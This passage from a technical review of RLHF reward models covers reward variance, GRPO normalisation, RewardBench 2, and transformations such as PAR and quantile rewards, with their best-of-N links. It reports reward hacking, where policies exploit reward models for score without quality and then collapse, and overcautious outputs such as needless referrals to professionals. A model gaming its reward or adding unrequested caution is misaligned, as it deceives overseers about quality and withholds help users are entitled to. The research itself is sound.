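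Razin and colleagues also prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each possible response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise true quality by a given amount. They show that the same policy can improve quickly with a reward model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly, provided that the model scores one good response far above all the others and the starting policy sometimes produces that response. With 1,000 possible responses, such a reward model's rank accuracy could be as low as 0.2 percent.

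In the same setting, which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy, so a single leaderboard can't rank them correctly for every policy. If each reward model gives a high score to a different good response, each works well for policies that already produce the response it scores highly and badly for policies that almost never do.

### Slow training with a perfect ranking

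To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and used ArmoRM's scores as a stand-in for true quality. They trained five imperfect reward models on pairs of responses labelled by ArmoRM. Some pairs came from the starting policy and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with responses by other models. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but had smaller differences between its scores. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale before comparing their variance.

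| Reward model | Reward variance | Rank accuracy, policy's own responses | Rank accuracy, UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 62% | 75% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM's ranking with reduced gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
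| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training used RLOO rather than PPO. RLOO compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses sampled for the same prompt.

True quality rose significantly more slowly with the perfect ranker with reduced gaps than with the less accurate models. Even ArmoRM's own scores, which were the definition of true quality here, improved the policy more slowly in the first couple of epochs than one of the imperfect models did. (An epoch is one pass through the training prompts.)

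After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the score used for training and at 0.83 with the rise in true quality. The average of variance and rank accuracy correlated better with the rise in true quality, at 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with that rise, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback responses.

These correlations cover only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to have low variance and perfect accuracy. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses fall together, as the table shows, so only the constructed model and the runs that used ArmoRM directly can separate their effects. The experiment is good evidence that a perfect ranking doesn't guarantee fast training, but weaker evidence that variance matters more than accuracy among reward models that developers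 would normally train.

The imperfect models' advantage was also temporary. With longer training, true quality under these models levelled off sooner and could fall, which is the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback responses but not on the policy's own were especially prone to this. Policies trained with more accurate models typically reached a given level of true quality with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

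A further experiment with four public reward models shows that high reward variance doesn't make up for low accuracy. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score of the four, 65.4, and the highest reward variance for every starting policy. Policies trained with it raised their scores the most, but their true quality didn't rise to match. The reward model that produced the highest true quality depended on the starting policy.

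Razin and colleagues prove that a perfect ranker is optimal for best-of-N with every policy and every N. The reward model with reduced gaps would therefore be optimal for best-of-N, although it was a poor choice for training.

Multiplying all of the reward model's scores by a constant would raise their variance, but in preliminary experiments this didn't change the pattern. Razin and colleagues suggest this is because a training run estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses. When the true gradient is close to zero, the estimate is mostly noise, and multiplying the scores multiplies that noise too.

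### What GRPO does to the size of a score

Some algorithms rescale the scores separately for every prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the best known, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO draws a group of $G$ responses, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

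The result is the advantage for every token of response $i$. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The advantages keep any uneven spacing within a group, so scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 3 give −0.66, −0.58, −0.50 and 1.73. But the division removes the overall size of the gaps, so the algorithm can't use it to detect that the responses to one prompt differ more than the responses to another.

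With a calibrated Bradley–Terry score, a gap of 3 between two responses means that nearly everyone prefers the higher-scoring one, while a gap of 0.1 means that people split almost evenly. If half the responses in a group have one score and the other half have another, GRPO gives them advantages of 1 and −1 whether the gap is 3 or 0.1.

The division also changes the effect of the KL penalty. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO adds the penalty to the update after the division. On a prompt where the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the division makes the advantages ten times as large but does not change the penalty, so the policy is trained as if $\beta$ were a tenth of its stated value. The policy can move furthest from the reference policy, relative to the gaps between scores, on prompts where the choice of response makes the least difference to the score.

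Noise makes small gaps even less reliable. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus random error. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.2 on every prompt. True quality then accounts for 96 percent of the variance in scores on a prompt where its standard deviation is 1, but only 20 percent on a prompt where it is 0.1. After the division, both prompts have advantages of the same average size, although those on the second are mostly noise. Without the division, the second prompt's advantages would be about a fifth as large as the first's. Relatedly, *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error in GRPO's estimate of a prompt's gradient has a lower bound inversely proportional to reward variance.

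When *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* removed the division in training with a Bradley–Terry reward model, the policy won more comparisons on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and its responses became more varied. With sparse, noise-free rewards, removing it made little difference.

### Why Dr. GRPO drops the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object to GRPO's division by the group standard deviation even when the reward is exact. They train on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the group mean leaves the expected update pointing toward a higher average reward. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so training no longer maximises average accuracy. They call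 this a difficulty bias. Their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), omits this division. It also omits GRPO's division by response length, because that division reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers.

How much does the division change? Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact answer for right-or-wrong rewards. If $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct, the group's standard deviation is

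$$\sigma_G = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The update points from the wrong answers toward the correct ones, and its length is proportional to $\sigma_G$ in GRPO and to $\sigma_G^2$ in Dr. GRPO. Both methods therefore give the most weight to problems whose answers are evenly split between correct and wrong, but the difference is smaller in GRPO. In a group of eight, $\sigma_G$ is 0.33 with one correct answer and 0.5 with four, so a problem with one correct answer has 66 percent of the weight of an evenly split one in GRPO and 44 percent in Dr. GRPO.

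For very large groups, GRPO in effect maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the success rate on a problem, while Dr. GRPO maximises the average of $p$ itself. Raising the success rate on a problem from 1 to 2 percent increases GRPO's objective about four times as much as raising it from 50 to 51 percent. Dr. GRPO's objective increases by the same amount in both cases. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, very easy and very hard problems provide 13.9 percent of the training signal without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, and 24.7 percent with it.

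Neither method learns anything from a group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, which is the extreme case of low reward variance. At a success rate of 5 percent, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Across Big-Math, 44 percent of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. A third method, DAPO, discards such groups and samples replacements.

The extra weight on hard problems can be useful if the reward is exact. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends dividing by the standard deviation as a form of adaptive gradient. But *Part I* (2025), a study of training methods for reasoning models, found that omitting the standard deviation made training more stable and effective on easy data, where nearly all the rewards were the same.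 Where rewards stayed spread out, both versions worked about equally well.

Liu and colleagues' experiments provide less evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because they removed that division and the division by length at the same time. Dr. GRPO kept wrong answers from growing longer during training and maintained reasoning performance. The change in length is what one would expect from removing the division by length.

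Dr. GRPO's advantages equal RLOO's multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, a constant that changing the learning rate can offset. The slow training that Razin and colleagues measured with RLOO should therefore affect Dr. GRPO too. Keeping GRPO's division by the standard deviation prevents the update from shrinking when all the score gaps on a prompt are small, but it also amplifies any noise in the scores.

### Close scores for equally good answers

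High reward variance helps only if the spread reflects quality. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model that scores "red" far above "green" produces high variance, but training on it just teaches the policy to say "red". *RewardBench 2* tests for this with its Ties subset, which has 102 prompts with several correct answers each.

The Ties score combines two requirements. Every correct answer must score above every wrong one, and the gap between the lowest correct answer and the highest wrong one must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers. Suppose a reward model scores "red" at 4.0, "green" at 3.9, "violet" at 1.5 and the wrong answer "brown" at 1.0. Its ranking is perfect, but it fails the second requirement because "red" scores 2.5 above "violet", while "violet" scores only 0.5 above "brown". If "violet" scored 3.7, the model would pass.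 The second requirement is meant to make reinforcement learning favour correct answers over wrong ones more strongly than it favours one correct answer over another.

Ties compares score gaps with other score gaps, so doubling every score doesn't change the result. It therefore tests the relative size of gaps, not pairwise calibration, and complements the calibration errors that other researchers calculated from the rest of the benchmark. Models can rank differently on Ties than they do overall. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average in the published table, 84.1, but scored 81.2 on Ties, below several models with lower averages.

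### From benchmark scores to trained policies

*RewardBench 2* also reports how well its scores predict results in use. For best-of-N, it drew 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, and had 113 reward models choose among them on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's average benchmark score and its average best-of-N result was 0.87. Scores on Ties had one of the weaker correlations with best-of-N results. *RewardBench 2* attributes this to the choice of tasks, but it would also be expected because best-of-N ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

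For PPO, the researchers trained the same language model with 17 of the reward models, using a KL coefficient of 0.05. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but between 49.8 and 68.5, a higher score made little difference. All the reward models in that range brought the policy to about the level of a version trained with DPO, which averaged 60.3.

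Some reward models with top benchmark scores did much worse in PPO. They had been built on a different model from the policy, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct, or trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Changing the base model had the largest effect, and lowering the KL coefficient to 0.0325 did not close the gap. The same reward models still did well in best-of-N. *RewardBench 2* advises developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the leading model itself.

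These results agree with Razin and colleagues' finding that the best reward model depends on the policy. But the results don't establish that low variance caused the poor runs, since a mismatched reward model may also rank the policy's responses less accurately than the benchmark's.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark that predicts both best-of-N and PPO results better than an earlier benchmark for personal preferences. Each pair contains two good responses, only one of which meets a particular user's stated needs. The best reward model reached 75.9 percent accuracy in its strongest category. The researchers judged the resulting policies by the same kind of personal criteria, so the benchmark is closer to the final test than a general one would be.

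In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which measurements of a reward model best predict what people think of the trained policy. They trained nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model, and put them on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes. The best version was rated 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model. Four of the nine were rated slightly below the original, though within the margin of error.

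Accuracy at ranking pairs of human-judged responses predicted the ratings best. A reward model's lowest accuracy in any prompt category was a better predictor than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category during training. How well a reward model ranked 20 language models against one another had almost no correlation with the ratings. That measurement averages over many responses, so a reward model can score well on it even if it often misjudges individual pairs.

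This is not good evidence for Sun and colleagues' case for order alone, because Frick and colleagues trained with DPO. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 responses. The highest-scored response became the chosen one, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. Any increasing transformation of the scores would have produced the same training pairs, so the sizes of the gaps couldn't have affected the policies. Frick and colleagues also warn that PPO may require different properties in a reward model.

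## Rescaling scores before reinforcement learning

GRPO rescales the scores for each prompt just before an update. A developer can also pass every score through an increasing function before training starts. Best-of-N would still return the same responses, but PPO would aim at a different policy. The formula for the ideal policy stays the same, with the transformed score $u(x,y)$ in place of the raw one:

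$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,u(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\propto$ means "proportional to". Since Bai and colleagues trained on raw scores, researchers have developed two alternatives: a reward that levels off once a response is good enough, and a reward that records only how a response ranks against those of the reference policy.

### Paying less to improve a good response

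Wang's group starts from the goal of training and works back to the reward. In Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, the goal is a policy that writes what the reference policy would write if every response had to be "good". By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each response's original probability by its probability of being good, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. An exponent of $1/\beta$ controls how strongly the policy favours good responses:

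$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; P(\text{good} \mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

This equals PPO's ideal policy when $u = \log P(\text{good} \mid x,y)$. To get that probability from a reward model, the researchers count a response as good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response with score $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model then gives

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

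In the centred log-sigmoid transformation, centring means subtracting the reference score, which cancels any constant the reward model adds to all the scores for a prompt.

The slope of $u$ equals $\sigma(r_{\text{ref}} - r)$, the predicted chance that a person would prefer the reference response. When $r$ is well below $r_{\text{ref}}$, the slope is close to 1 and the transformed reward rises almost as fast as the raw score, but the slope falls toward 0 as $r$ rises well above $r_{\text{ref}}$.

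Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent of the time. Their raw scores differ by 2.3, so at $\beta = 1$, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by 10. Training on the transformed scores multiplies them by only 1.01. If the reference response is already good, a reader would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

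If the reference score is too low, the reward levels off while responses are still poor. If it is too high, every response falls on the nearly straight part of the curve, and the transformation changes little. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues took the reference score from variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used the estimated 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores on each prompt.

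They trained a small PaLM 2 policy with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using many values of $\beta$. At every KL divergence, the transformed reward produced higher win rates than the raw score. One of the two judges was a larger reward model that counted a helpfulness win only if the response beat the 85th percentile of the reference policy. This favours the transformation, which used the same percentile as its reference. The transformed reward also had higher win rates under the other judge, a PaLM 2 model that compared each response with an ordinary one from the reference policy.

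At matched KL divergence, the policies trained on transformed rewards wrote fewer responses with very low or very high scores. They also less often formatted answers as lists or told users to consult a professional, two behaviors that the reward models overrated. The second resembles the exaggerated advice to seek therapy that Bai and colleagues saw.

In tests on helpfulness, neither part of the transformation worked alone. Centring without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because it doesn't change PPO's ideal policy. The log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the raw score. It effectively sets the reference score to 0 on every prompt, but Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so that reference may be far too high or far too low, depending on the prompt.

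### Adding scores for two goals

The logarithm also allows goals to be combined by adding their transformed scores. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability that the response is good in both respects is the product of the two probabilities. The sum of the transformed scores is the logarithm of that product.

Suppose one response beats the reference 90 percent of the time on each of two goals, and another does so 45 percent of the time on the first goal and 99 percent on the second. Their raw scores have the same sum, so the second response's excellent performance on one goal fully makes up for its mediocre performance on the other. The probability of being good on both goals is 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second, and at $\beta = 1$ the transformed sum favours the first by a factor of 1.8.

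Here the transformation affects best-of-N too, because transforming two scores before adding them can change the order of the responses, which transforming a single score never does. Wang and colleagues drew up to 191 responses per prompt and selected the one with the highest combined score. They counted a response as a win if it beat the reference policy's median on both goals. The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum of raw scores, both in best-of-N and in PPO. The difference was much larger at high KL divergence in PPO, where the policy overoptimised the raw sum.

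The definition of a win favours a method designed to satisfy both goals at once. The PPO runs used only helpfulness prompts, so they don't test whether the transformation would have prevented the excessive caution that Bai and colleagues traced to training on both kinds of prompt.

### Estimated preference as the reward

The log-sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower one, so a very bad response can still receive a large negative reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, limit the reward at both ends by leaving out the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares a response with $M$ responses $z_1, \dots, z_M$ from the reference policy:

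$$u(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,z_m)\big)$$

The PAR reward is the estimated probability that a person would prefer the response over one from the reference policy. If the reward model is pairwise calibrated, the average reward is the policy's real win rate against the reference policy.

The table shows how much each reward increases when the raw score rises by 1 point, with a single reference response.

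| Score relative to the reference response | Raw score | Centred log-sigmoid | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 below to 2 below | 1 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| From equal to 1 above | 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| From 3 above to 4 above | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

PAR gives little extra reward for improving a terrible response, while the log-sigmoid gives the most for it. Fu and colleagues chose PAR's shape because the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so most early score gaps are near zero, where PAR is steepest.

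In their most dramatic run, they trained Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google, with PPO on raw scores for Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. Between about 1,500 and 2,500 steps, the policy exploited the reward model, raising its score without a matching gain in quality. After about 2,600 steps the score collapsed, and the win rate against the starting policy, judged by GPT-5-nano, fell to zero. Llama 3.1 8B also went from overoptimisation to collapse. With PAR, both models trained stably.

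Overoptimisation can't explain the second stage, because a policy that exploits a reward model keeps its high score. Fu and colleagues attribute the collapse to PPO's value function, which has to predict the reward. Large, widely spread rewards are hard to predict, and poor predictions produce misleading advantages. Fu and colleagues prove that PAR limits the variance of the total reward, but with their settings the limit is a million, which is too high to tell us much. The value function's measured losses are better evidence, since they were smaller and steadier with PAR.

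Results with GRPO, which has no value function, fit this explanation. PAR made less difference with GRPO, although it still helped on Llama 3.1 8B, where the final win rate was near 0.62 with PAR and 0.52 without it. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which may reduce PAR's effect because it cancels any change that shrinks all the score gaps on a prompt by the same factor.

PAR had little effect on Qwen3-4B. PPO training on raw scores was already stable, and under GRPO the raw score ended with a slightly higher win rate than PAR (0.84 against 0.81). Fu and colleagues suggest that earlier reasoning training made this model less sensitive to the shape of the reward, but they didn't test the idea. They also acknowledge that PAR does little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint in a run. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, which gives a developer more time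 to stop training.

### How much of the gain comes from smaller rewards?

In a separate comparison on Gemma2-2B, Fu and colleagues trained policies with PAR and seven other methods. After one pass through the data, the policy trained on raw scores had a length-adjusted win rate of 0.1 percent against the starting model on AlpacaEval. The win rate was 70.8 percent with PAR and 47.6 percent with the centred log-sigmoid, which therefore did no better than the starting model.

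These runs used the same KL coefficient, 0.005. PAR compresses the scores into a range of width 1, which makes the KL penalty larger relative to the reward. Subtracting the lowest score seen so far and dividing by the range has the same effect but doesn't level off at high scores, and it reached a win rate of 67.0 percent. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw scores also improved the win rate. Much of PAR's lead over raw scores may come from a stronger effective penalty, which a developer could get by tuning the KL coefficient $\beta$.

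The shape of the curve seems to matter in longer runs. The win rate of the policy trained with range-scaled scores fell during a second pass through the data, while PAR's stayed high. The comparison with the log-sigmoid is less informative, because Wang and colleagues had tested their log-sigmoid method across many values of $\beta$.

Results from both studies support centring the scores. Applying a sigmoid to the raw score, without a reference response, did much worse than PAR, and using one reference response per prompt worked about as well as using ten.

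Fu and colleagues also checked the reward model's pairwise calibration on responses from trained policies. They compared its estimated preference for these responses over the reference policy's with the responses' win rate, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, another language model. The estimated preference and the win rate rose together until the preference reached about 0.8, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.4. Above that, the estimate predicted the win rate much less well.

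This is more direct evidence of miscalibration at high scores than Bai and colleagues' plot, because it covers the responses that optimisation produces. But PAR still rewards the policy for moving from 0.8 to 1, and at $\beta = 0.005$ that extra 0.2 multiplies the odds in the ideal policy by $e^{40}$. PAR slows the policy's progress into the unreliable range, but a long enough run could still take it there.

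### From preference to rank

If a response scores 0.1 above a reference response, PAR gives it 0.52 of a win. A quantile reward gives it a whole win, however small the gap. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, a project at Google, define the calibrated reward of a response as

$$C(x,y) = P\big(r(x,z) < r(x,y)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(r(x,z) = r(x,y)\big)$$

where $z$ is a random response from the reference policy to the same prompt. This is the score that quantile calibration requires.

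To test whether ordinary scores are already quantile calibrated, the researchers took a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data and scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts. They plotted each response's score against its rank among the 100. Calibrated scores would lie on the diagonal. On most prompts the scores were far from it, and the distance varied between prompts.

Balashankar and colleagues conclude from this test that reward models are typically miscalibrated, but the test can't detect wrong score gaps. If most responses to a prompt are of middling quality, a reward model with perfect pairwise calibration will give most of them similar scores, and the points will fall off the diagonal. Bai and colleagues found good pairwise calibration on the same kind of data. The plot does show that scores are distributed differently on each prompt, so a single $\beta$ has a different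 effect on each.

To estimate the calibrated reward, the researchers draw $K = 100$ responses to each training prompt from the reference policy and score them before PPO begins. During training, a new response earns the share of the $K$ scores that it beats, with half credit for ties. For a given prompt, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every estimate is within 0.14 of the true value. Estimates near the top are usually closer, but any response that beats all 100 gets 1, so the estimate can't distinguish a response in the top hundredth from one in the top thousandth.

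Applying an increasing function to the scores does not change $C$, so only errors in how the scores rank the responses can affect the result, as in best-of-N sampling.

### Uniform rewards and a known constant

When ties are negligible, the calibrated rewards of the reference policy's responses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If a response $y_u$ beats a share $u$ of the others, a random response scores no higher than $y_u$ with probability $u$. The random response's calibrated reward is therefore at most $u$ with probability $u$, which is the definition of a uniform distribution. Every prompt starts training with the same reward variance, 1/12, so no prompt has a tiny gradient just because its raw scores are close together.

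A second consequence concerns $Z(x)$, the constant that makes the probabilities in PPO's ideal policy sum to one. It is the average of $e^{u/\beta}$ over the reference policy's responses, which for raw scores depends on the prompt and is very hard to estimate. For a uniform reward it is a simple integral:

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, $Z$ is about 2,200. The ideal policy multiplies the probability of the best response by $e^{10}/Z$, or about 10, and the probability of a median response by about 0.07. In general, no response can become more than about $1/\beta$ times as likely as before. Raw scores have no such limit, so a single response with a huge, mistaken score can get most of the policy's probability.

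Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), use the constant to replace PPO with a regression. Taking logarithms of the formula for the ideal policy gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = C(x,y) - \beta \log Z$$

Everything on the right side of the equation is known, so QRPO trains the policy to minimize the squared difference between the two sides. The responses can come from a stored dataset, whereas PPO has to sample new ones from the current policy. DPO can also use stored responses, but it needs them in pairs so that subtracting one response's equation from the other's cancels the unknown $Z(x)$. Estimating $Z(x)$ directly is impractical when $\beta$ is small, because a few rare high scores dominate the average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that it would take about $10^{40}$ samples for normally distributed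 scores with a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$.

The formula also shows that the ideal policy raises the probability of a response only if its rescaled score exceeds $\beta \log Z$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this threshold is 0.77, so the response has to beat 77 percent of those from the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.01$, it has to beat 95 percent.

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method they compared. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests a program passed, QRPO's average pass rate was 32.7 percent, compared with 30.2 percent for DPO and 20.9 percent for the starting model. In chat, QRPO had the highest length-adjusted win rates when training started from a Llama model, and roughly matched the best alternatives when it started from a Mistral model.

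These results support the regression more than precise quantiles. The chat models used only one reference response per prompt with one dataset, and three with the other. With a single reference response, the reward is 1 if the training response beats it and 0 otherwise. More reference responses helped steadily when the training responses came from the reference policy itself. They helped little when the training responses came from a stronger model, because nearly all of those responses ranked near the top anyway.

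### When PPO and best-of-N aim at the same distribution

Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the quantile, $u = \log C$. Then $e^{u/\beta}$ is $C^{1/\beta}$, and setting $\beta = 1/(N-1)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; C(x,y)^{N-1}$$

The average of $C^{N-1}$ over a uniform distribution is $1/N$, so the exact formula is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = N\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; C(x,y)^{N-1}$$

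This is the best-of-N distribution. A response wins if it is one of the $N$ draws and the other $N-1$ score lower, and the probability that the others score lower is $C^{N-1}$. The target distribution for PPO is therefore best-of-4 with a KL coefficient of 1/3, and best-of-64 with a coefficient of 1/63. A policy that reached the best-of-64 target would give best-of-64 quality from a single response, although a real PPO run may not reach it.

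The match is exact only when repeated draws are negligible. In the earlier example with four equally likely responses, the calibrated rewards are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. With the log-quantile reward and $\beta = 1/3$, the ideal policy produces A to D with probabilities of 0.2, 5, 25 and 69 percent, close to the 0.4, 6, 25 and 68 percent of best-of-4. Both reward models in that example now lead to the same policy because they rank the responses in the same order.

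The plain quantile reward has a different justification. A policy's average calibrated reward is its win rate against the reference policy, as judged by the reward model:

$$E_{y \sim \pi}\,[C(x,y)] = P\big(\text{a response from } \pi \text{ beats one from } \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

PPO with this reward therefore maximises the win rate minus the KL penalty. The log-quantile version comes close to the same trade-off. Balashankar and colleagues tested the plain version by training PaLM 2 policies and judging them with a larger reward model. At a given KL divergence, these policies had higher win rates than those trained with other methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and about the same on summaries of Reddit posts. The plain version performed about as well as GRPO.

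They also report that calibrated reward models were less affected by misleading cues. They added a phrase such as "Sure" to the preferred responses in the training data, then tested the models on pairs with the phrase in the worse response. The calibrated models ranked more of these pairs correctly. The quantile transformation alone can't explain this, because it never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt.

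### Training a policy that best-of-N will sample from

Developers can also train a policy with PPO and then use best-of-N to choose among its responses. In that case, the training target should be how often the best of $N$ responses from the trained policy beats the best of $N$ from the reference policy, rather than the win rate of a single response.

Balashankar and colleagues prove that some transformation of the reward makes PPO's objective optimal for this purpose. Because calibrated rewards are uniform on every prompt, the transformation depends only on $N$ and $\beta$, and not on the reward model or the reference policy. It satisfies

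$$\Phi(u) = -N^2 \int_u^1 F(v)^{N-1}\, v^{N-1}\, dv$$

where $u$ is now the calibrated reward and $F(v)$ is the share of the trained policy's responses with a calibrated reward of at most $v$. The slope of $\Phi$ at $u$ is $N F(u)^{N-1}$ times $N u^{N-1}$. Improving a response past $u$ changes the outcome only if the policy's other $N-1$ responses fall below $u$ and the best response from the reference policy lies right at $u$. The slope is the product of these two factors, counted over all $N$ draws.

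Since $F$ depends on the policy that the transformation produces, the researchers solve for both by repeated substitution. They can do this without training a language model by using a toy problem in which a response is a number between 0 and 1. For best-of-4, the simple function $e^{10u}$ was almost as good as the exact solution. With this function, moving a response from the 90th percentile to the top increases its reward 55 times as much as moving it from the 50th to the 60th.

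This is nearly the opposite of the centred log-sigmoid, which rewards improvements to the best responses least. The difference comes from how the developer uses the policy. A bad response does real harm if it is the only one sampled, since users will see it, but little harm under best-of-4, which discards the three lowest-scoring responses and needs only one excellent one.

With $e^{10u}$ as the reward, best-of-4 win rates against the reference policy were up to 3 percent higher than the best competing method's on helpfulness and up to 8 percent higher on summaries. The gains were larger at N = 32. The competing methods included PPO on raw scores and two methods that train a policy to imitate best-of-N. This reward puts so much weight on the highest scores that it also relies on the part of the score range where best-of-N is most vulnerable to errors.

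### Ten nearly identical responses

Quantiles discard the size of the gaps between scores, which is sometimes informative. Suppose one prompt has ten equally likely responses that score 2.00, 2.01, and so on up to 2.09, and another has ten that score from 1 to 10. For both prompts, the calibrated rewards run from 0.05 to 0.95, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the best response over the worst by $e^9$, about 8,100.

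On the first prompt, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that only 52 percent of people prefer the best response to the worst. Noise or a quirk of wording could easily determine the order of such close scores, and the policy would learn that quirk in training. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, creates a similar problem. With the same ten responses as references and the same $\beta$, PAR multiplies the odds by 1.25 on the first prompt and about 3,200 on the second.

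Balashankar and colleagues set out to maximise the win rate, which counts a narrow victory as much as a wide one. In any case, Bradley–Terry gaps measure agreement rather than quality. They also found that, on the helpfulness task, the judge's average raw score at a given KL divergence was higher with the quantile reward than with the other methods, so optimising for rank didn't noticeably reduce the size of the improvements there. This was a single task, though, and an average could hide prompts where the policy learned only noise.

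The reply is weaker when people are the judges. The quantile reward treats the predicted result of every comparison as certain, but people split almost evenly over two similar responses. In both examples, the best response has a quantile reward of 0.95 against the ten responses to its own prompt. If the reward model has pairwise calibration, people would choose that response over a random one of the ten 51 percent of the time on the first prompt and 90 percent on the second. PAR's reward would then equal these human win rates, which makes it the better choice even for someone who cares only about winning. Quantiles are safer when the order of the scores is reliable but the size of the gaps between them is not.

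A win rate is also a poor goal when some losses are much worse than others. A policy that narrowly wins on 19 prompts out of 20 and gives dangerous advice on the last has a win rate of 95 percent. The centred log-sigmoid is more suitable here because its penalty keeps growing as a response gets worse.

Quantile rewards also become less informative as the policy improves. Once nearly all its responses outscore the 100 stored ones, they get rewards close to 1, which leaves the policy little to learn from. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training in rounds, using the latest policy as the new reference policy each time.

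When rewards take only a few values, such as pass or fail, many answers tie, so the calibrated rewards are no longer uniform and the formula for $Z$ doesn't apply. The gap between passing and failing answers then depends on how ties are counted. InfAlign gives half credit for a tie, which makes the gap 0.5 on every prompt. QRPO gives full credit, which makes the gap equal to the reference policy's success rate. If the reference policy solves a problem 5 percent of the time, a correct answer would earn 1 under QRPO and a wrong one 0.95.

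## When the highest-scoring answer stops being the best: the top of the score range in best-of-N

As N grows, best-of-N depends increasingly on how the reward model ranks a few responses at the top of its score range. If it ranks them wrongly, drawing more responses can make the returned answer worse. In October 2026, Gui and colleagues worked out when this can happen and how a developer can check for it before choosing N.

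### True quality at each score quantile

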